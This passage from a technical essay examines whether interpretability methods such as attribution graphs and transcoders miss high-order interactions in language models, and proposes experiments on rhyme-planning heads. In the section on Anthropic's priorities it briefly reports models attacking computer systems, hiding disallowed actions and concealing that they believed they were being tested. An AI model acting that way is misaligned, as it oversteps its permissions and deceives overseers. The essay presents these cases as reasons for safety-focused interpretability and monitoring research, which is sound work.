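The best defence of attribution graphs is that researchers can test them on the original model. If a graph shows that one feature raises another, strengthening the first in the original model should strengthen the second. Ameisen and colleagues found that the results of such experiments generally matched their graphs in direction and pattern, with some deviations. In the experiments on rhymes, the graph also correctly identified which features to change and where. Neuronpedia, an open platform for interpretability research, describes replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

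This is good evidence that the graphs capture important parts of the mechanism. If coherence were too entangled to simplify, interventions based on a simplified picture should fail more often than they do. But Ameisen and colleagues compare their method to approximating a curve by its slope at one point, which is accurate nearby and can be badly wrong further away. An interaction may barely show when a researcher changes one feature and become obvious only when they change several, so a graph can pass most single-feature tests and still miss it.

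### Interference weights

An attribution graph describes a model's computation on one prompt. To explain the model in general, researchers would need the weights between all its features, but superposition makes those weights hard to interpret. Olah, Turner and Conerly point out in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025) that if two layers store their features in superposition, the weights between those features overlap too.

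In the earlier network that stores two features in one number, the first readout has a weight of 1 from the first feature and −1 from the second. The −1 is an interference weight, which exists only because the two features share a number. It makes the second feature appear to suppress the first, but such suppression has no function in the network.

Olah and colleagues trained a toy network to store 100 features in 20 numbers, then trained a second from a different starting point. The useful weights were positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated version with 128 features and 16 numbers, useful and interfering weights overlapped in size, so ignoring the small ones wouldn't separate them. Removing each weight and checking whether the network gets worse would, but with ten million features there would be 100 trillion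 possible weights to test.

Attribution graphs largely avoid the problem because they include only features that are active on the prompt. According to Olah and colleagues, this was the main reason for developing them. However, each graph shows only how features combine on one prompt. The effects of two features might add on one prompt and interact on another, and neither graph would show the general rule.

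The two sides also disagree most directly about interference weights. Claflin sees the overlap between features as information about how concepts combine, while Olah and colleagues describe it as essentially noise. Their toy-network results support the second view, but they decided in advance which connections between features each network had to reproduce, so any other connection counted as noise. They ask readers to treat all their results with low confidence and say that the idea of ignoring interference weights in alignment research "warrants serious scrutiny". If Claflin is right about even some of the overlap, filtering it out would erase real interactions.

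### Features spread across layers

A model may keep the same information in its residual stream for many layers and gradually strengthen it. If each layer has its own autoencoder, the graph would show this information as a long chain of copies of one feature. As with the "accountant" and "an" features, removing links from such a chain can suggest a large interaction even if each step only passes the information on.

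A crosscoder avoids this by reading the activations of several layers at once and reconstructing them all from one shared set of features. Information that persists through ten layers can then be represented by one feature. A cross-layer transcoder also shares features across layers, but each feature reads from a single layer. Ameisen and colleagues found that using a cross-layer transcoder simplified their graphs considerably and matched the model's output better than using separate transcoders for each layer.

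The simplification can change the order of an interaction. Suppose a model first computes whether A and B are both present, then combines the result with C two layers later, so that it performs two second-order interactions in sequence. A cross-layer transcoder might learn a single feature that activates only when A, B and C are all present and writes directly to the later layer. The output would be right, but the graph would show a third-order interaction that the model never computes in one step. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their replacement model may use different mechanisms from the original, which is why they check it with interventions. Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders therefore mostly move interactions, sometimes to places where the original model doesn't have them.

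Studying neurons directly would avoid replacement networks and their errors. When the field began, hardly any neurons in the last layer of the image network InceptionV1 made sense. Cammarata reports in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If neurons in language models turn out to be as easy to interpret, describing the models in terms of neurons would lose no interactions to reconstruction error. But a list of what each neuron means hides joint effects just as a list of features does, so researchers would still have to test neurons in groups.

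### A change of priorities at Anthropic

Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed attribution graphs, has since moved its main effort elsewhere. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact, but now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team, which includes Smith, had already announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

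Most of the reasons Lindsey gives for this are practical. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators need to know what led to this. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their output reveals less. These reasons don't depend on the order of the interactions. Lindsey does also say that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, which supporters of the erasure claim could see as an admission. But a model could have too many features for a complete account even if their effects simply added together.

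*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer method that does not use an additive decoder. It trains two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, this method helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

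A description in words can express a combination of concepts without a separate feature for it and without assuming that the concepts combine additively, so in that respect it suits joint effects better than a sparse autoencoder does. But the description doesn't show which heads or neurons produced the activation, or whether they had to act together. Lindsey says that such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, although Anthropic already uses them in its monitoring. They reveal less about how components interact than an attribution graph does, because a graph at least has links that a researcher can cut.

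## What experiment could decide the question?

No one seems to have published an experiment that removes only the high-order interactions from a language model and then checks whether its text stays coherent. Two proposed experiments could come close to this test. One would measure every interaction among a few heads that carry a plan, and the other would limit the order of the interactions in part of a model. Researchers have already run smaller or related versions of each.

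### Results that would count for and against

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Coefficients above second order that clearly exceed the noise, on new prompts and several output scales | Coefficients above second order that are all too small to matter |
| Dependence | Planning or consistency fails when only the high-order part is missing | A version limited to pairs plans as well as the original |
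| Erasure | A joint effect that nobody can recover from a method's results, even with more data | Correct predictions of the joint effect from those results |

An experiment can put an upper limit on how much high-order interactions contribute to a particular behaviour, but no experiment can rule them out across a whole model, because there will always be untested groups of neurons and layers.

The erasure claim is easier to test. Researchers could build an attribution graph for a couplet, use it to predict the effect of replacing each combination of heads, and then run the replacements. If a graph with frozen attention predicted the effects wrongly and one with feature interactions predicted them correctly, the errors would come from freezing attention, not from sparse features in general.

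### All 32 combinations of the rhyme heads

Ma and Rui found that replacing the top three heads at the line break in Gemma-3-27B hardly changed the rhyme, but replacing five changed it about half the time. There are 32 ways to replace some, all or none of the five. Measuring all 32 would give every interaction coefficient: five for single heads, ten for pairs, ten for groups of three, five for groups of four and one for all five.

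The main explanations would then imply different coefficients. Suppose for simplicity that a successful replacement always changes the rhyme. If the change requires all five heads, the fifth-order coefficient is 1 and the others are zero. If any four heads are enough, each group of four has a coefficient of 1 and the group of five has −4. If the change requires both the fourth and fifth heads and no others, only that pair has a non-zero coefficient.

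Three of the heads are in layer 28 and two are in layer 30, so replacing the output of a layer-28 head may also change the outputs of the layer-30 heads. A researcher can prevent this by fixing each head's output at its recorded value from either prompt. Repeating the experiment without fixing the layer-30 heads would show how much of the interaction comes from the layer-28 heads' effect on them.

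Percentages alone would be misleading. In the earlier example, each head adds 1.57 to the log-odds of the new rhyme, so the heads don't interact on the log-odds scale. Yet the rate of the new rhyme rises from almost zero to 46%, and Möbius inversion of the percentages assigns about 41 of those 46 points to interactions of third order or higher.

The experiment therefore needs log-odds too, but a rate of zero has no finite log-odds. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving the model the second line up to its last word and recording the probabilities of words with each rhyme, which involves no random sampling. They would still need full completions to see whether the model would have written a different line to prepare for the rhyme.

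*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) has already done an exhaustive test on a simpler task, name completion. It took ten of the heads GPT-2 small uses for this task, chosen to cover different functions, and measured all 1,024 combinations. Three of the heads showed almost no effect when tested alone but contributed in pairs. One of them was head 9 in layer 9, the name mover whose loss the rest of the model largely makes up for. The main results for these heads concern pairs, but the same measurements are enough to calculate interactions of every higher order among the ten heads.

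### How many completions it takes

With n completions and a true rate p, the standard error of a measured rate is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

which is 0.05 for 100 completions and a rate of one half. The fifth-order coefficient adds or subtracts all 32 rates. If their errors are independent, its standard error is √32 × 0.05, or about 0.28, so an interaction of 0.2 would be lost in the noise. Getting the standard error down to 0.05 takes 32 times as many completions, which is 3,200 for each combination and 102,400 in total.

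This is the worst case, because estimates of rates near zero vary less. If the rhyme changes only when all five heads are replaced, 31 of the rates will be close to zero. With 100 completions per combination, the standard error would be only about 0.05, for a coefficient of about 0.46. So 3,200 completions in total might be enough to recognise a simple rule. The larger number would be needed to measure a mixture of small interactions, or to show that there are none.

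Reusing prompts further increases the number of completions needed. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, and their interval for replacing the whole residual stream implies a standard error of about 0.077, compared with 0.048 for 100 independent completions. Their 100 completions therefore gave about as much precision as 40 independent ones. With the same degree of clustering, the experiment would need roughly 250,000 completions instead of 102,400.

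A better design would use thousands of couplets with one or two completions each. It would also use the same couplets for all 32 combinations, so that some of the differences between couplets cancel.

### Limiting the order of part of a model

The rhyme experiment could show that a plan involves high-order interactions, but not what the model would write without them. To find out, researchers could replace a block of layers in a trained model with a function of limited order. The third-order version would be

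g(x) = c + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼₖ(xᵢ, xⱼ, xₖ)

where the x's are the heads or features that feed into the block and each f can have any shape. The second-order version leaves out the last sum, and the first-order version leaves out the last two. With 50 inputs, there would be 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three.

The limit has to apply to the whole block. If each layer had its own second-order replacement, the layers could together produce interactions of much higher order, as in the squaring networks of Rende and colleagues.

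A limited version would probably predict text worse than the original, and a model that predicts badly can become incoherent for many reasons. Each limited version should therefore be compared with a model that has the same overall prediction loss. Researchers could make this model by adding random noise to the original block until the losses match. The table gives invented results for a version limited to pairs.

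| Version | Loss | Lines that rhyme | Stories with consistent names |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 3.00 | 60% | 95% |
| Original with noise | 3.10 | 55% | 90% |
| Pairs only, if planning needs higher orders | 3.10 | 15% | 40% |
| Pairs only, if it does not | 3.10 | 55% | 90% |

If the dependence claim is true, planning and long-range consistency should fail before ordinary prediction does, as in the third row. Rende and colleagues couldn't test this with their clones, because their low-order models were also shallower and fitted the stories less well.

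A success would be more informative than a failure. If the pairwise version planned as well as the original, planning would not need higher-order interactions within that block. If it planned badly, the cause might just be poorly chosen units or poor training. To rule that out, the researchers would have to show that a third-order version, trained in the same way, restored the planning.

Some of the tools for such an experiment already exist. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives formulas for the best linear and quadratic approximations to a feed-forward network when its inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the quadratic approximation explained more than 95% of the variance in the output. The paper also cites work in which quadratic functions replaced the feed-forward layers of transformers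 without a significant loss of performance.

Results for GPT-2 small are less encouraging. Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, subtracted the best linear approximation from the output of a feed-forward layer and fitted polynomials of degree 2 to 7 to the remainder. On the tokens with the largest remainders, R² never exceeded 0.06 in layer 9 or 0.26 in layer 11. Balogh concludes that the neurons work more like switches that determine which tokens get non-linear processing.

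That doesn't mean the layers depend on high-order interactions. A neuron that switches on when a single input passes a threshold has only a first-order effect, but a low-degree polynomial fits a sharp switch poorly. The formula above therefore limits the number of inputs in each term but not the shape of the function. Some of the fits may also have had too little data, because a full cubic in the 50 inputs that Balogh used has 23,426 terms.

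### Searching among millions of groups

Both experiments must start from a short list of components, because testing every group would take too long. GPT-2 small's heads form 487,344 groups of three and 481,008,528 groups of five. A computer that tested a thousand groups per second on one prompt would finish the groups of three in about eight minutes and the groups of five in five and a half days. With a thousand prompts, the groups of five would take 15 years. Vaidyanathan and colleagues say that only a full combinatorial or recursive search is guaranteed to account for all interactions, which makes exact methods impractical for current models.

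The alternatives are faster because they make assumptions about where the interactions are. The table gives the approximate number of runs each method needs for one prompt and 144 heads. The numbers for the last two methods are calculated from their published formulas.

| Method | Runs | What it assumes | What it can miss |
|---|---:|---|---|
| All groups of up to three | 498,000 | No important interactions above third order | Higher orders |
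| Guided search from three known heads | 283 | The known heads belong to the mechanism | Groups without any of them, and effects that cancel |
| Random sampling | Any number | Important groups appear often enough in the samples | Rare combinations |
| SPEX | 27,500 | Few large interactions, in groups of up to about five | Many weak interactions |
| ProxySPEX | 2,000–8,000 | Large interactions come with smaller ones inside them | Isolated high-order interactions |

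Guided search takes the least compute. Gong and colleagues, for example, used it to find backups. But it can't find the first members of an unknown mechanism.

Random sampling rarely replaces five particular heads together unless it also replaces many others. If a researcher replaces each head with a probability of one half, all five are replaced in one run out of 32, but about 70 others are replaced too, and the model may no longer work. If the probability is one in ten, only about 14 others are replaced, but all five are replaced together in one run out of 100,000.

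Sparse recovery avoids much of this by fitting all the runs at once. Kang and colleagues limit the effect of noise by estimating parity terms, but converting these terms into interaction coefficients amplifies the noise again. In Butler and colleagues' formula, the fifth-order coefficient for a group is −32 times the sum of the parity terms for that group and every larger group that contains it, so an error of 0.01 in one term becomes an error of 0.32 in the coefficient.

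Finding a large set of components does not show that all of them must cooperate, because a better search might find a smaller set. The algorithm in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) searches for a small set sufficient for a prediction. It succeeded for 96% of predictions in some models and 44% in others, and the paper reports every size as an upper bound.

### Controls

If a researcher tests all 487,344 groups of three heads and accepts any result that chance would produce 5% of the time, about 24,000 groups would pass even if no heads interacted. The researcher should therefore choose groups using one set of prompts and measure them on another.

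The experiment also needs to compare the chosen heads with random heads from the same layers, including random sets whose removal does about as much damage. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, grouped heads by how similarly they were active, then removed each group and compared the damage with that from matched random groups. In OLMoE-1B-7B, the grouping scored about three standard deviations above random groupings, but removing the group improved the model's predictions, so it was not the circuit it appeared to be.

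Random sets of neurons can also show which measurements are informative. In GPT-2 small, Balogh found seven neurons that are usually active and an eighth that is mostly active when they are not. On a scale where 100% means that the eighth is never active together with any of the seven, the average was 95.8%, and 220 of 1,000 random sets with roughly similar activity rates scored higher. But none of the random sets matched how steeply the eighth neuron's activity fell as more of the seven became active.

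Replacement values should come from real prompts where possible, to keep the model close to its normal range. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compared patching a circuit with setting it to zero. The effects differed in all five cases, by 0.224 to 0.852, so one method can't substitute for the other.

Researchers should test insertion as well as removal, starting once from the prompt with the old rhyme and once from the prompt with the new one. The five rhyme heads have 32 combinations, so this takes 64 measurements and in effect treats the rest of the model as a sixth component. If other routes support the original rhyme, the two sets of 32 measurements should differ.

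Finally, the analysis should be repeated with different units and output scales. An interaction among heads might disappear when the units are directions in the residual stream, or when the output is measured in log-odds instead of percentages. The interaction would still be real, but it would be weaker evidence that the model itself needs many parts to act together.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a way to test a complete hypothesis about a mechanism. The researcher writes down which parts of a model matter and what each one represents. A program then replaces each part's activity with that part's activity on other inputs, which should be equivalent if the hypothesis is right. It makes these replacements throughout the model at once and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

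For example, a network might receive three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, and the output depends on whether at least one of them is. The first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A should represent the same thing for both inputs, and the program can swap A's activity between them. If part C is irrelevant under the hypothesis, the program can replace C's activity with its activity on any other input.

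Ma and Rui suggest causal scrubbing to test whether Gemma-3-27B uses the rhyme information at the line break. The method could also test whether the five heads jointly carry anything besides the rhyme. Researchers would replace each head's output with its output on another couplet with the same rhyme, first taking all five outputs from one couplet and then taking each from a different one. If the model rhymed well in the first case but not the second, its rhyming would depend on some match between the heads' outputs beyond the rhyme itself.

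Even if mixing the couplets made no difference, the model might still need all five heads, because each would still carry the right rhyme. Causal scrubbing would therefore add to the test of 32 combinations but couldn't replace it.

Mixing can also make a wrong hypothesis look better. Suppose two heads always make the same error, either both +1 or both −1, so the errors add up to +2 or −2. If the program samples the heads independently, the errors cancel half the time, and the model may do better than it would with its normal activity. Redwood Research lists this among the method's limitations.

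In a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced, the hypotheses recovered 72 to 88% of the performance, and the most detailed one recovered the least. In a two-layer model that continues repeated sequences, a simple hypothesis recovered 35%. A revised version recovered 86%, and its changes included letting an attention head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one.

Such percentages are hard to judge. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later wrote that he was confused about what they mean and that the results had led the team to give up interpretability research. The proposed rhyme test depends less on interpreting the percentages, because it compares two scrubbed versions of the same model.
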